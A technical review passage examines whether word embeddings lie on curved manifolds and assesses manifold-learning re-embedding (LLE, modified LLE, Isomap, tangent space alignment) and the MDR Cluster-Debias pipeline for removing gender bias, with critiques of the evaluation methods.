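Kataiwa, Hakaze and Ohki (2025), in *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of the embeddings in question. For each word they measured the distances d₁ to d₅ to its five nearest neighbours and calculated

dimension = 1 / (average of ln(d₅/d_i) for i = 1 to 4).

In a high-dimensional space, most of a sphere's volume lies near its surface, so the five neighbours are all at nearly the same distance. The logarithms are then small and the estimate is large. The combined estimate for all words was 24.8 for both GloVe and word2vec and 13.2 for FastText, although all three use 300 coordinates. Random 300-dimensional vectors scored 130, so the method underestimates high dimensions, but the word vectors still scored far lower than the random ones.

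Word vectors look 25-dimensional up close but extend in 300 directions, as a heavily folded sheet would. The low local dimension alone does not imply a bend, because a flat 25-dimensional sheet would have it too. But a flat sheet would have no variance beyond the 25th principal component, and Mu and Viswanath found that the variance falls steeply over roughly the first ten components and then stays about level over the rest. This combination is probably the best evidence for premise 2 in the older embeddings.

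Clumps of words would also produce a low dimension estimate. If a word's five nearest neighbours are at distances of 0.88, 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 1, the formula gives a dimension of 13. If the first neighbour is instead a near-duplicate at 0.50, as *cars* might be for *car*, the estimate drops below 5. A vocabulary full of plurals and spelling variants could therefore have a low estimate without lying on any manifold. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports a related pattern in the language model GPT2-medium. When few principal components cover 95% of the variance among 1,200 neighbours, those neighbours tend to be close in meaning.

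### Testing for a manifold directly

Estimating a dimension assumes that the vectors lie on a manifold. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tested that assumption in four language models. Such a model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its first layer stores one fixed vector per token, much like a word embedding.

The test counts how many tokens lie within a distance r of a given token as r grows. On a d-dimensional manifold, the count grows in proportion to r^d, so the log of the count plotted against log r is a straight line with slope d. If the slope changes significantly, at a threshold of p = 0.001, the test rejects the manifold hypothesis for that token. Sharp bends can also change the slope, so the test uses only radii below an estimate of the manifold's "reach", which is small where the manifold bends sharply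 or nearly touches itself. Robinson and colleagues estimated the reach by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens.

They also tested a looser hypothesis, that the tokens form a fibre bundle. On a long, narrow strip, for example, the number of points inside a small circle grows roughly with the square of its radius r, but once the circle is wider than the strip, the number grows roughly in proportion to r. A fibre bundle therefore allows the slope to fall as r increases, so the test rejects the hypothesis only where the slope rises.

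| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Fibre bundle rejected | Median dimension, small radii | Median dimension, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 108 | 5 |

The test rejected a manifold at between 0.10% and 0.14% of tokens, but a threshold of 0.001 applied to each token separately would reject about 0.1% by chance. Robinson and colleagues describe their smallest p-values as accounting for multiple testing. Even if those values were uncorrected, the smallest in each model would remain significant after correction for the whole vocabulary. For GPT2, it is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which becomes 0.0015 when multiplied by the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. At least a few of the rejections therefore look real, and strictly speaking one is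 enough to rule out a manifold, since a manifold has to be smooth everywhere.

Many of the rejected tokens are word fragments or can only begin a word. Some, such as *affect* and *monitor*, have more than one meaning or grammatical role. Robinson and colleagues suggest that this may cause the irregularity. They also prove that irregularities can carry through to a model's output under certain conditions, and predict that prompts containing these tokens will produce less stable answers.

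They also argue that the dimension varies too much from token to token for the whole table to be one manifold. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, traces much of that variation to a group of unusually short vectors. Two long vectors of length ρ at right angles are 1.41ρ apart, but each is only about ρ from the short vectors, which lie near the origin. The nearest neighbours of most tokens are therefore short vectors, all at nearly the same distance, which makes the estimated dimension very large.

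Quemy removed the shortest tenth of GPT2's vectors and reran Robinson and colleagues' test on 4,000 tokens. The median dimension at small radii fell from 507 to 41, while the number of rejected tokens only fell from three to two. This suggests that the short vectors caused most of the extreme dimensions but not the few rejections. Across 11 models, including recent ones such as K3 and GLM-4.7, the same removal brought most estimates to between about 10 and 20, though Qwen 3.8-27B was a clear exception at 74. Scaling all vectors to length 1 usually had a similar effect. Kataiwa and colleagues used unscaled vectors, so short ones could have inflated their figures for GloVe and word2vec too.

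The question remains open for the older embeddings, because neither Robinson and colleagues nor Quemy tested one. The method would work on any set of points, so someone could run it on GloVe. A rejection could mean either a sharp bend or a point where no smooth surface fits, and a failure to reject would not show that a manifold exists. A cloud that is irregular at one point in a thousand might still be smooth enough to unfold usefully. Manifold-learning algorithms return new coordinates whether or not the original points lie on a manifold, so their output is no evidence for premise 2.

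### Words that do form curves

Some families of words clearly lie on curves. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that the months of the year form a circle and historical years form a smooth curve. They trace this to a symmetry in text, meaning that how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. For such a repeating pattern, the best-fitting coordinates are waves, so month m goes to (cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12)), a point on a circle.

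Karkada and colleagues prove the result for word-embedding models and find the same shapes in large language models. The geometry persists even after they remove every sentence that names two months together. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, including those of musical chords, where it predicts the circle of fifths.

So at least some word vectors lie on curves, and noise is not the cause. Gender differs from the months because a pair such as *he* and *she* has only two members, and two points always lie on a straight line. Curvature can affect gender only if the direction from the male word to the female word changes from one part of the vocabulary to another.

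### When curvature would defeat linear deletion

Hard debiasing scales every vector to length 1, so the whole vocabulary lies on a curved surface, a sphere. Deleting g still sets every neutral word's gender component to exactly zero, so curvature alone doesn't support premise 3.

Two made-up arrangements show what else it needs. Let each word have a topic, represented by an angle θ from 10 to 350 degrees, so that the words form a ring with a small gap. In the first arrangement, the female and male rings have the same radius and sit one above the other:

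(cos θ, sin θ, 0.1) and (cos θ, sin θ, −0.1).

The cloud is curved, but gender is just the third coordinate, height. Deleting that coordinate makes the two words for each topic identical, so no unfolding is necessary.

In the second arrangement, the rings lie in the same plane, one inside the other. Each word is at (r cos θ, r sin θ), with r = 1 for female words and r = 1.2 for male words. The difference between the two words for a topic is 0.2(cos θ, sin θ), which points in a different direction for every topic. If we ignore the small gap, the best straight line classifies only 59% of the words correctly, while a circle of radius 1.1 separates them perfectly.

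Deleting the horizontal direction leaves each word with only its vertical coordinate, r sin θ. Any word with a value above 1 or below −1 must be male, and this identifies about 37% of the outer ring. Labeling those words male and the rest female is correct for 69% of all words. Deleting any other direction in the plane gives about the same result.

A real embedding leaks more, because its other coordinates also contain information about the topic. Suppose a third coordinate records θ. For a word at 30 degrees, the value left after the deletion is 0.5 if the word is female and 0.6 if it is male, so anyone who knows the angle can work out the radius. This fails only at 180 degrees, where both values are zero. The radius can also be recovered after deleting any other single direction, except at isolated points where the two rings overlap in projection.

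Unfolding solves the problem by using θ and r as the new coordinates. The rings become two parallel straight lines, and deleting r merges them while keeping the topics in order. Even here the unfolding isn't exact. The outer ring is 20% longer than the inner one, so an algorithm that preserved distances along both rings could not produce these coordinates.

Premise 3 requires gender to behave like the nested rings rather than the stacked ones. For words that are gendered by definition, the evidence is against this. In the nested rings, the top two principal components of the pair differences would explain nearly equal shares of the variance. Bolukbasi et al. and Kresin et al. found that in real embeddings the first component explains clearly more than any other. The step from a male word to its female counterpart points in much the same direction for most pairs.

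Stereotyped words, which are the ones that cluster, could still differ from words that come in gendered pairs. *Nurse* and *engineer* have no opposite-gender counterparts to subtract, so pair differences cannot show whether they lie on a curved manifold. The evidence would have to come from comparing a curved boundary with a flat one on the same debiased words, which Gonen and Goldberg did not do.

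## Re-embedding word vectors with locally linear embedding

Premise 4 holds that re-embedding flattens the manifold. It uses locally linear embedding (LLE), which Roweis and Saul introduced in *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction by Locally Linear Embedding* (2000) to describe data that have thousands of coordinates with only a few. In a longer account, *Think Globally, Fit Locally* (2003), Saul and Roweis compare the method to cutting a curved sheet into small patches with scissors and laying them out on a table. Each patch is nearly flat, so moving it only shifts, turns or rescales it, and its points keep their relative positions.

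One example of LLE uses 961 images of the same face in different places against random noise. Each image has 3,009 pixels and so 3,009 coordinates, but two numbers are enough to give the face's position. LLE recovered a two-dimensional map of the positions, placing images with the face in a corner at the corners of the map. PCA did not keep neighbouring images together.

### The three stages of LLE

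Take N points X_1, ..., X_N with D coordinates each. LLE gives each one a new vector Y_i with d coordinates.

1. For each point, find its K nearest neighbours by straight-line distance.

2. Find the weights W_ij that best rebuild each point from its neighbours, by minimising

   E(W) = Σ_i ‖X_i − Σ_j W_ij X_j‖².

   The weights for each point must add up to 1, and W_ij is zero unless X_j is a neighbour of X_i.

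3. Keep the weights and find the new coordinates that fit them best, by minimising

   Φ(Y) = Σ_i ‖Y_i − Σ_j W_ij Y_j‖²,

   under the constraints that the Y_i average to zero and that (1/N) Σ_i Y_i Y_i′ = I, where I is the identity matrix.

Stage 2 computes the weights separately for each point. For a point x with neighbours η_1, ..., η_K, the program builds a K × K matrix G with entries G_jk = (x − η_j) · (x − η_k). It solves Σ_k G_jk w_k = 1 for every j, then divides the weights w_k by their sum. If K is larger than D, many sets of weights reconstruct x exactly, so the program adds a small number to the diagonal of G to select one.

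Rotating or rescaling a point together with its neighbours doesn't change its weights. Shifting the points together doesn't either, because the weights add up to 1. So the weights from the curved sheet should still fit after the patches have moved to the table. Shearing a patch, which can turn a square into a slanted parallelogram, generally does change the weights.

The constraints in stage 3 rule out useless answers, such as putting every point at zero, which would fit any weights perfectly. The second constraint gives each new coordinate a variance of 1 and makes the coordinates uncorrelated. If Y is a table with one row per point, this constraint is Y′Y = I, apart from the factor N.

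LLE gets the new coordinates from the eigenvectors of the matrix M = (I − W)′(I − W). An eigenvector of M is a list of numbers that M only multiplies by a constant, called the eigenvalue. Here, a smaller eigenvalue means a smaller rebuilding error. The smallest eigenvalue is zero, and its eigenvector gives every point the same value. LLE discards that eigenvector and uses those with the next d smallest eigenvalues as coordinates. Increasing d therefore adds coordinates without changing the earlier ones. This stage does not use the original vectors directly, since M depends only on the weights.

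In a made-up example, five points are evenly spaced along a half-circle of radius 1, with K = 2 and one new coordinate. Each of the three inner points has a neighbour on either side, both with a weight of 0.5. Both neighbours of an end point lie on the same side, so its weights are 1.71 and −0.71.

| Angle on the half-circle | Horizontal position | LLE coordinate | Exact unrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
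| 180° | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 135° | −0.71 | −0.56 | −0.5 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table lists the LLE coordinates rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The horizontal position, which is also the first principal component, squeezes the points together near the ends. LLE removes most of this distortion, but the result is not exact because there are so few points.

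### Placing words outside the sample

These three stages give coordinates only to the points in the sample. Saul and Roweis suggest a simple rule for a new point x:

1. Find its K nearest neighbours in the sample.
2. Find the weights w_j, adding up to 1, that minimise ‖x − Σ_j w_j X_j‖².
3. Apply the same weights to the neighbours' new coordinates: y = Σ_j w_j Y_j.

A new point at 67.5° on the half-circle lies midway between the points at 90° and 45°. Its weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and its new coordinate is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.28.

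Saul and Roweis tested the rule on 11,000 images of handwritten digits. They fitted LLE to half of them with 18 neighbours, placed the other half with the rule, and trained simple classifiers to recognise the digits. With only a few coordinates, the classifiers made far fewer errors using LLE than using PCA, but this advantage disappeared as the number of coordinates approached 18. Saul and Roweis also warn that the new coordinates can jump when a small change in x gives it different neighbours.

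### How Hasan and Curry applied it to words

Hasan and Curry used GloVe vectors that others had already trained. One family, called 6B, comes from 6 billion words of Wikipedia and news text and has versions with 50, 100, 200 and 300 dimensions. The other, 42B, comes from 42 billion words of web pages and has 300 dimensions. Their procedure, MDR, works as follows:

1. Scale every vector to length 1 and sort the words by frequency.
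2. Take a window of 1,001 consecutive words from the list.
3. Fit LLE to the window with K = 1,000 and as many new coordinates as the vectors already have.
4. Use the rule for new points to re-embed any other word.

Fitting LLE to the whole vocabulary would be very slow. Hasan and Curry also expected frequent words to represent the manifold better, because their vectors are learned from more text. But the window has to start after stop words such as *the* and *of*. In their main results, it starts between the 5,000th and the 15,000th most frequent word.

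Stage 1 selects a surprisingly large number of neighbours. In a window of 1,001 words, it selects all 1,000 of the others as neighbours for each word, so MDR does not work by fitting small patches. Saul and Roweis used between 4 and 24 neighbours in their image examples.

### Gains on large embeddings, losses on small ones

Hasan and Curry tested the result on WS353 and on RG65, a set of 65 noun pairs. The score is 100 times the Spearman correlation between the cosines and the human ratings. It depends only on the order of the pairs, so identical rankings score 100.

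| GloVe vectors | WS353, original | WS353, re-embedded | RG65, original | RG65, re-embedded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6B, 50 dimensions | 61.2 | 56.6 | 60.2 | 53.0 |
| 6B, 100 dimensions | 64.5 | 64.3 | 65.3 | 67.3 |
| 6B, 200 dimensions | 68.5 | 69.7 | 75.5 | 76.0 |
| 6B, 300 dimensions | 65.8 | 70.3 | 75.5 | 80.5 |
| 42B, 300 dimensions | 75.2 | 78.4 | 80.0 | 83.4 |

Re-embedding raised seven of the ten scores, by 0.5 to 5.0 points. But with 50 dimensions, it lowered the WS353 score by 4.6 points and the RG65 score by 7.2. Hasan and Curry conclude that the method needs good vectors to begin with.

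The gains at 300 dimensions are consistent across both sets of vectors and both tests, so they are probably real, but their size is uncertain. With 65 pairs, a correlation near 0.80 has a standard error of about 4.5 points, although comparing two embeddings on the same pairs cancels some of that error. The table also averages over window positions that Hasan and Curry call effective, apparently based on the same two test sets.

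They also prepared the vectors differently. For the original embeddings, they stretched each coordinate to run from −1 to 1 and then scaled the vectors to length 1. For re-embedding, they only scaled the vectors to length 1. This could account for some of the difference in scores.

They then varied the settings one at a time, mostly with the 42B vectors and WS353:

| Setting | Range | Effect on the score |
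|---|---|---|
| Window start | top of the list to about rank 30,000 | modest among the most frequent words, then mostly above the original, then a gradual decline |
| Window length | about 1,000 to 5,000 words | best when close to K, with a slight drop and then little change |
| Neighbours (K) | 300 to 1,700, with a window of K + 1 | little change |
| Output dimensions | 5 to 300 | better the closer to 300 |

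The starting point of the window mattered most, but the number of output dimensions is most relevant to the argument about curvature. Manifold learning normally reduces the number of coordinates, but doing so here made the scores worse. Hasan and Curry explain that GloVe vectors, unlike raw pixels, are already a compact summary, so dropping coordinates loses information.

That is a reasonable explanation, but it fits poorly with the idea that LLE finds a curved surface of low dimension. If the words lay on a surface of about 25 dimensions, as the local estimates of Kataiwa, Hakaze and Ohki suggest, and LLE had unrolled it, about 25 coordinates should be nearly enough. The evidence isn't decisive, because several of LLE's first coordinates can describe different patterns along the same long direction of a surface. Still, LLE works best here when all the coordinates are kept, so there is little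 sign that it has found a simpler shape.

### Several sets of weights per word

In *Refining Word Representations by Manifold Learning*, Chu, Lin and colleagues (2019) kept Hasan and Curry's approach but replaced LLE with modified LLE. Zhang and Wang (2006) had developed modified LLE in *MLLE* because LLE's single set of weights per point is fragile. When a point has many neighbours, quite different sets of weights can rebuild it almost equally well, and the new coordinates depend on which set the program uses. In one example with 20 points on a plane and four neighbours each, LLE failed to recover the layout even with exactly optimal weights.

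Modified LLE uses several sets of weights for each point and looks for coordinates that fit them all:

Φ(Y) = Σ_i Σ_l ‖Y_i − Σ_j w_ij^(l) Y_j‖²,

where l runs over the sets of weights for point i. The constraints on Y are essentially the same as in LLE. A point with K neighbours on a d-dimensional surface can have up to K − d sets, and the algorithm uses fewer where the surface bends sharply. On a rolled sheet with a rectangular hole, LLE distorted the unrolled shape badly, while modified LLE recovered it well.

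Chu and colleagues also changed how they found neighbours. They measured distance along the shortest path through a network linking nearby words, adjusted for each word's average distance from the others. To place a new word, they computed several sets of weights and chose the position that best fitted them all. They kept the original number of dimensions, which ranged from 50 to 300.

The paper's text gives 300 to 1,000 neighbours and windows of 1,001 to 2,001 words. The captions of its results swap these ranges, which would require more neighbours than the window has words.

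Modified LLE scored higher than the original vectors in nine of the ten comparisons that Hasan and Curry made. It turned plain LLE's losses at 50 dimensions into gains, with WS353 rising from 61.2 to 63.2 and RG65 from 60.2 to 64.4. With the 42B vectors, where plain LLE already worked, modified LLE scored about the same (78.6 against 78.4 on WS353 and 83.5 against 83.4 on RG65).

A second experiment covered eight test sets. It is useful because it also includes Mu and Viswanath's linear correction, which subtracts the average vector and deletes the top principal components. They have scores on six of the sets:

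| Test set | Word pairs | Original GloVe | Linear correction | LLE | Modified LLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RG65 | 65 | 76.9 | 74.4 | 74.7 | 77.2 |
| WS353 | 353 | 71.3 | 76.8 | 77.1 | 78.4 |
| MTurk | 287 | 69.3 | 70.9 | 71.9 | 72.8 |
| MEN | 3,000 | 80.5 | 81.8 | 83.4 | 84.2 |
| SimLex-999 | 999 | 40.8 | 45.0 | 48.1 | 49.4 |
| SimVerb-3500 | 3,500 | 28.3 | 32.2 | 36.6 | 37.3 |

Both versions of LLE beat the linear correction on every set. Plain LLE's lead is negligible on RG65 and WS353, but it is 4.3 points on the 3,500 verb pairs, which is hard to attribute to chance. The linear correction lowered the score on RG65. On the other sets, it achieved between about a third and three quarters of modified LLE's gain.

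This is better evidence for manifold learning than Hasan and Curry's own results, but it has problems. The linear scores match Mu and Viswanath's published scores, so Chu and colleagues probably copied them. In Mu and Viswanath's experiment, the original vectors scored 73.8 on WS353 rather than 71.3, so the columns may not all start from the same embedding. Deleting two directions is also a mild correction, and a stronger linear one might close the gap.

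### Global distances and local planes

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2020), who are not the team that developed GN-GloVe, tried two further algorithms in *Manifold Learning-based Word Representation Refinement Incorporating Global and Local Information*. One preserves distances across the whole sample, and the other preserves the local shape around each word. They objected that LLE's weights depend heavily on the choice of neighbours and that combining neighbours in both the old and the new space takes too long.

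The global method uses Isomap, which works in three steps:

1. Link each word to its K nearest neighbours, with the straight-line distance as the length of the link.
2. Find the shortest path through the links between every two words. Its length is an estimate of the geodesic distance.
3. Find coordinates whose straight-line distances match these path lengths as closely as possible.

For step 3, let S be the matrix of squared path lengths. The program computes B = −½HSH, where H is the matrix that subtracts averages. If the path lengths were exact straight-line distances, B would contain the dot products of the centred vectors. The new coordinates are the eigenvectors of B with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

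The local method uses local tangent space alignment, which Zhang and Zha introduced in *Principal Manifolds and Nonlinear Dimension Reduction*. PCA on a word and its neighbours gives a flat plane that approximates the surface near that word, and each neighbour has a position θ on the plane. The algorithm then looks for new coordinates in which every neighbourhood is as close as possible to a linear transformation of its own plane. It minimises

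Σ_i Σ_j ‖(Y_ij − Ȳ_i) − L_i θ_ij‖²,

where Y_ij is the new position of neighbour j of word i, Ȳ_i is the average over the neighbourhood, and L_i is a matrix that the algorithm is free to choose. As in LLE, the new coordinates must be uncorrelated and have equal variance.

Zhao and colleagues kept every dimension of the original vectors, so with 300 dimensions and hundreds of neighbours, each plane is essentially the whole space. They report windows of 300 to 1,000 words and 300 to 1,500 neighbours, though a word cannot have more neighbours than there are other words in its window. The table shows the change in score from the original GloVe vectors, alongside Chu and colleagues' results.

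| GloVe vectors | WS353, modified LLE | WS353, Isomap | WS353, tangent space | RG65, modified LLE | RG65, Isomap | RG65, tangent space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6B, 50 dimensions | +2.0 | −2.5 | 0.0 | +4.2 | +7.4 | +2.4 |
| 6B, 100 dimensions | +0.1 | −0.4 | +1.9 | +3.5 | +7.2 | +8.0 |
| 6B, 200 dimensions | −1.5 | −3.1 | −0.3 | +3.9 | +1.6 | +6.0 |
| 6B, 300 dimensions | +2.1 | +1.4 | +3.5 | +5.6 | +7.9 | +7.6 |
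| 42B, 300 dimensions | +3.4 | −3.1 | +3.6 | +3.5 | +4.5 | +6.5 |

The tangent-space method did best overall. With the 42B vectors, it scored close to modified LLE on WS353. This is not surprising, since Zhang and Wang had shown that the two algorithms solve very similar problems. Isomap improved all five scores on the small RG65 set but lowered four of the five on WS353.

Zhao and colleagues also tested 300-dimensional word2vec and FastText vectors on seven sets of ratings. The average scores are:

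| Vectors | Original | LLE | Modified LLE | Isomap | Tangent space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 61.9 | 63.9 | 64.7 | 63.2 | 65.2 |
| FastText | 65.2 | 67.7 | 69.3 | 67.0 | 70.2 |

The gains are therefore not limited to GloVe. Zhao and colleagues report larger gains of up to 10.2 points for GloVe on the same seven datasets, but their comparison seems to mix different vectors. On WS353 and RG65, the tangent-space scores match those for the 42B vectors, the Isomap scores match those for the 300-dimensional 6B vectors, and the scores for the original embedding match neither.

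### The method closest to unfolding gains least

Of the four algorithms, Isomap comes closest to the kind of unfolding the argument depends on, because it tries to make straight-line distance equal to distance along the manifold. Yet it has the lowest average of the four on both word2vec and FastText, when it should do well if curvature were the main reason cosines disagree with human ratings.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that local geometry matters more than global geometry and that global distances may bring in noise. Noise is a known weakness of methods that rely on global distances. The scikit-learn software library's user guide, *Manifold learning*, explains that noisy points can form a bridge between parts of a manifold that should be far apart, and a shortest path will then cross it.

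This was also a weak test of Isomap. With at least 300 neighbours in a window of at most 1,000 words, each word is linked directly to at least 30% of the others, so few paths have to follow a bend. If every word were linked to every other, the shortest paths would be straight lines and Isomap would give the same result as PCA. Its poor scores therefore don't show that the word cloud is flat.

Another difference between the algorithms may explain the results better. LLE, modified LLE and the tangent-space method all force the new coordinates to have equal variance, while Isomap lets the variances differ. This rescaling can change cosines a good deal even in a flat space, so it could account for some of the improvement from those three methods, which gain the most. None of the three teams tested the rescaling on its own.

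*Refining electronic medical records representation in manifold subspace* (2022) later applied the idea to medical text by re-embedding word vectors from patient records with neighbourhood preserving embedding. The standard form of that algorithm is a linear variant of LLE. It multiplies every vector by the same matrix, so it cannot straighten a curve.

### Similarity ratings are not a test of bias

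Hasan and Curry, Chu and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues all measured how well word vectors agreed with human ratings of similarity or relatedness. None of them measured gender bias, and Hasan and Curry left even word analogies for future work. Premise 5 requires that the step from male to female words become more uniform across the vocabulary, and closer agreement with human ratings does not imply that it has.

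The two goals could even conflict. *Nurse* and *receptionist* stay close together after hard debiasing, and people might well rate them as similar too. If those ratings partly reflect a stereotype, an embedding that matches them better will preserve the stereotype. Du and Joseph therefore needed to test separately whether MDR helps with debiasing.

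## The MDR Cluster-Debias pipeline and its results

According to premise 5, deleting one direction removes more of the stereotype once re-embedding has flattened the word cloud. Du and Joseph ran the main direct test of this. They had two explanations for the leftover clusters, a poorly chosen gender direction and a curved word cloud. Their pipeline addresses both by using MDR to unfold the manifold, then Cluster-Debias to find a better direction to delete.

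### How the pipeline works

Du and Joseph trained 300-dimensional GloVe vectors for 362,179 words on a 2017 copy of English Wikipedia. They fitted LLE to a window of 1,000 words, starting at the 5,000th most frequent word, and used the result to re-embed the whole vocabulary. They followed Hasan and Curry's advice on the window length and chose the starting point so that neither very common nor very rare words would dominate the fit. They don't give the number of neighbours, but a window of this size allows at most 999.

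Cluster-Debias has five steps:

1. Subtract the vector for *she* from the vector for *he*.
2. Measure each word's gender association along this line.
3. Select the 1,000 words nearest to *he* and the 1,000 nearest to *she*.
4. Run PCA on these 2,000 vectors and take the first component, a unit vector p.
5. Delete that component from every word: w′ = w − (w · p)p.

In step 3, Du and Joseph treat the most biased words and the nearest neighbours of *he* and *she* as the same thing. The two lists could differ, because a word like *who* may be close to both pronouns without leaning towards either.

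Hard debiasing deletes a direction estimated from gendered pairs. Cluster-Debias uses its one pair only to select words, then computes the direction from those words. It also has no list of exempt words, so *grandmother* loses its component along p just as *nurse* does.

Nothing in step 4 refers to gender. The first component reflects gender only if gender is the main difference among the 2,000 words. Suppose that the two groups have means m and −m and the same scatter around their means. The covariance matrix, from which PCA computes its components, is then

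Σ + mm′,

where Σ describes the scatter within each group. If the squared length of m is much larger than any variance in Σ, the first component points almost exactly along m, and deleting it brings the two group means together. If the words vary more by topic than by gender, the first component will describe topic instead, and the deletion will do little about gender.

### Results on the embedding tests

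Du and Joseph used the tests that Gonen and Goldberg designed. The table shows how well k-means and an RBF-kernel SVM recovered the original gender labels; guessing would score about 0.5. The last column gives the correlation between a profession's original gender association and the share of male-labelled words among its neighbours.

| Vectors | K-means accuracy | SVM accuracy | Profession correlation |
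|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.820 |
| Hard debiasing | 0.925 | 0.89 | 0.606 |
| GN-GloVe | 0.856 | 0.97 | 0.792 |
| Cluster-Debias alone | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| MDR alone | 1.000 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| MDR, then Cluster-Debias | 0.556 | 0.518 | 0.38 |
| MDR, then hard debiasing | 0.915 | 0.86 | 0.38 |

Cluster-Debias broke up the clusters without any unfolding. Its k-means accuracy was 53%, and adding MDR did not improve on that result. MDR alone left the clusters intact and may have strengthened them, since the profession correlation was higher than for the original vectors.

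Combining the two steps helped on the other measures. The SVM's accuracy fell from 80% with Cluster-Debias alone to 51.8% with the full pipeline, and the profession correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.38. The SVM still scored 99% after MDR alone and 86% after MDR with hard debiasing, so re-embedding alone does not explain the drop in its accuracy.

Du and Joseph take these results as support for both of their explanations. Cluster-Debias and hard debiasing each delete a single direction, yet only Cluster-Debias removed the clusters, so they conclude that hard debiasing deletes the wrong one. Cluster-Debias alone stopped k-means, but not the SVM, from finding the groups, while the full pipeline stopped both. They infer that the SVM had been detecting gender from the manifold structure, which MDR removed.

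### Another reading of the SVM result

The first conclusion is plausible. The second depends on treating k-means as a test for linear information and the SVM as a test for curved information, but the two methods also differ in that only the SVM learns from the gender labels.

Suppose that after the deletion, words differ by topic, with values of 1 or −1 on one coordinate, and still differ slightly by gender, with values of 0.2 or −0.2 on another. K-means will split the words by topic and match the gender labels only half the time. A linear classifier trained on the labels can use the second coordinate to get every word right. This could explain the gap between 53% and 80%. Du and Joseph did not train a linear classifier, which would have helped to tell the two explanations apart.

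MDR did make a single deletion more thorough. Unfolding may be the reason, but LLE also gives the new coordinates equal variance, and this rescaling could change the first principal component even if the word cloud were flat.

The result for MDR with hard debiasing also fits poorly with premise 5. If unfolding made "towards female" point the same way everywhere, a direction estimated from *mother*–*father* and similar pairs should have worked well for stereotyped words too, but k-means still matched 91.5% of the labels. If hard debiasing uses the wrong direction even in the new space, as Du and Joseph could reply, then unfolding has not solved the problem it was meant to solve. The profession correlation is more favourable to them, since it was 0.38 with either deletion method after MDR.

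### Baselines from different embeddings

Du and Joseph copied the first three rows of their results from Gonen and Goldberg, who had used different vectors. The row for hard debiasing, labelled "Hard-GloVe", actually contains results for the Google News word2vec embedding. The row for the original vectors combines a k-means score from word2vec with a profession correlation from GloVe.

The k-means comparison of 91.5% with 92.5% is weak evidence that MDR improves hard debiasing, because the two figures come from different embeddings, GloVe and word2vec. Dawkins (2021), in *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection*, applied hard debiasing to GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia text from 2017 and reported accuracies of 79.0% for k-means and 94.6% for an RBF-kernel SVM. Wang and colleagues reported a lower k-means accuracy for hard-debiased GloVe, 62.1%.

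Against these figures, re-embedding before hard debiasing seems to strengthen the clusters while lowering the SVM's accuracy by about 9 points. The comparison is rough because Dawkins clustered 1,500 words rather than 1,000 and the teams trained their vectors separately, but it gives no sign that MDR helps hard debiasing remove clusters. The comparison between Cluster-Debias with and without MDR avoids this problem because Du and Joseph computed both rows from their own vectors.

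### Overlap between fitting and testing

Cluster-Debias uses the 1,000 words nearest to each pronoun to find the direction it deletes, and the k-means test uses the 500 nearest to each. If the program ranks words the same way in both steps, every test word also helped determine that direction when Cluster-Debias is used without MDR. With MDR, the lists may differ somewhat, because the program would select the words for Cluster-Debias in the new space, while the test words come from the original one.

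This makes a low k-means score almost automatic. With two groups, k-means is designed to find the split with the greatest distance between group centres, weighted by group size. That split usually follows the first principal component, which Cluster-Debias computes from largely the same words used in the k-means test and then deletes. A score near 50% shows that the deletion worked on those words, but not that it would work on others.

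The overlap matters less for the SVM test, which uses the 5,000 most biased words, of which at most 2,000 helped to determine the component. Even if the SVM did no better than guessing on those 2,000, its overall accuracy of 51.8% would imply an accuracy of about 53% on the other 3,000, which is still close to chance. The overlap therefore can't explain why the full pipeline did so well on this test. Fitting the component on half of the biased words and testing on the other half would have shown whether the overlap explains the k-means result.

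Du and Joseph put their code and data on GitHub, but nobody seems to have published an independent replication. The University at Buffalo's record of the paper lists only two citations.

### What the WEAT results leave open

The WEAT tests compared male and female first names with three pairs of topics. These are the p-values for the new methods:

| Vectors | Career and family | Mathematics and arts | Science and arts |
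|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster-Debias alone | below 0.0001 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| MDR alone | below 0.0001 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| MDR, then Cluster-Debias | 0.00015 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| MDR, then hard debiasing | 0.002 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

The association of names with career and family remained after every method. Eight male and eight female names can be split into two equal groups in 12,870 ways, so a p-value of 0.00015 means that only about two of those splits gave a difference as large as the real one.

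For the other two topics, the debiased vectors gave no significant result, which Du and Joseph describe as showing no gender bias. The test cannot support that conclusion. With eight names on each side, an effect size of 0.5, conventionally considered medium, gives a p-value of roughly 0.17. The full pipeline's p-value of 0.26 corresponds to an effect size of about 0.33, which is between the conventional values for small (0.2) and medium. Du and Joseph do not report effect sizes, which would have shown how much of the association remained.

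Re-embedding can also change a WEAT result for reasons unrelated to gender. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) applied whitening, a linear rescaling that gives the vectors equal variance in every direction. They ran ten WEAT tests on seven models, including GloVe and word2vec. More than 30% of the 70 results gained or lost statistical significance, and some effect sizes rose while others fell. LLE imposes a similar condition on its output, so some of the changes after MDR could come from the rescaling.

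### WinoBias

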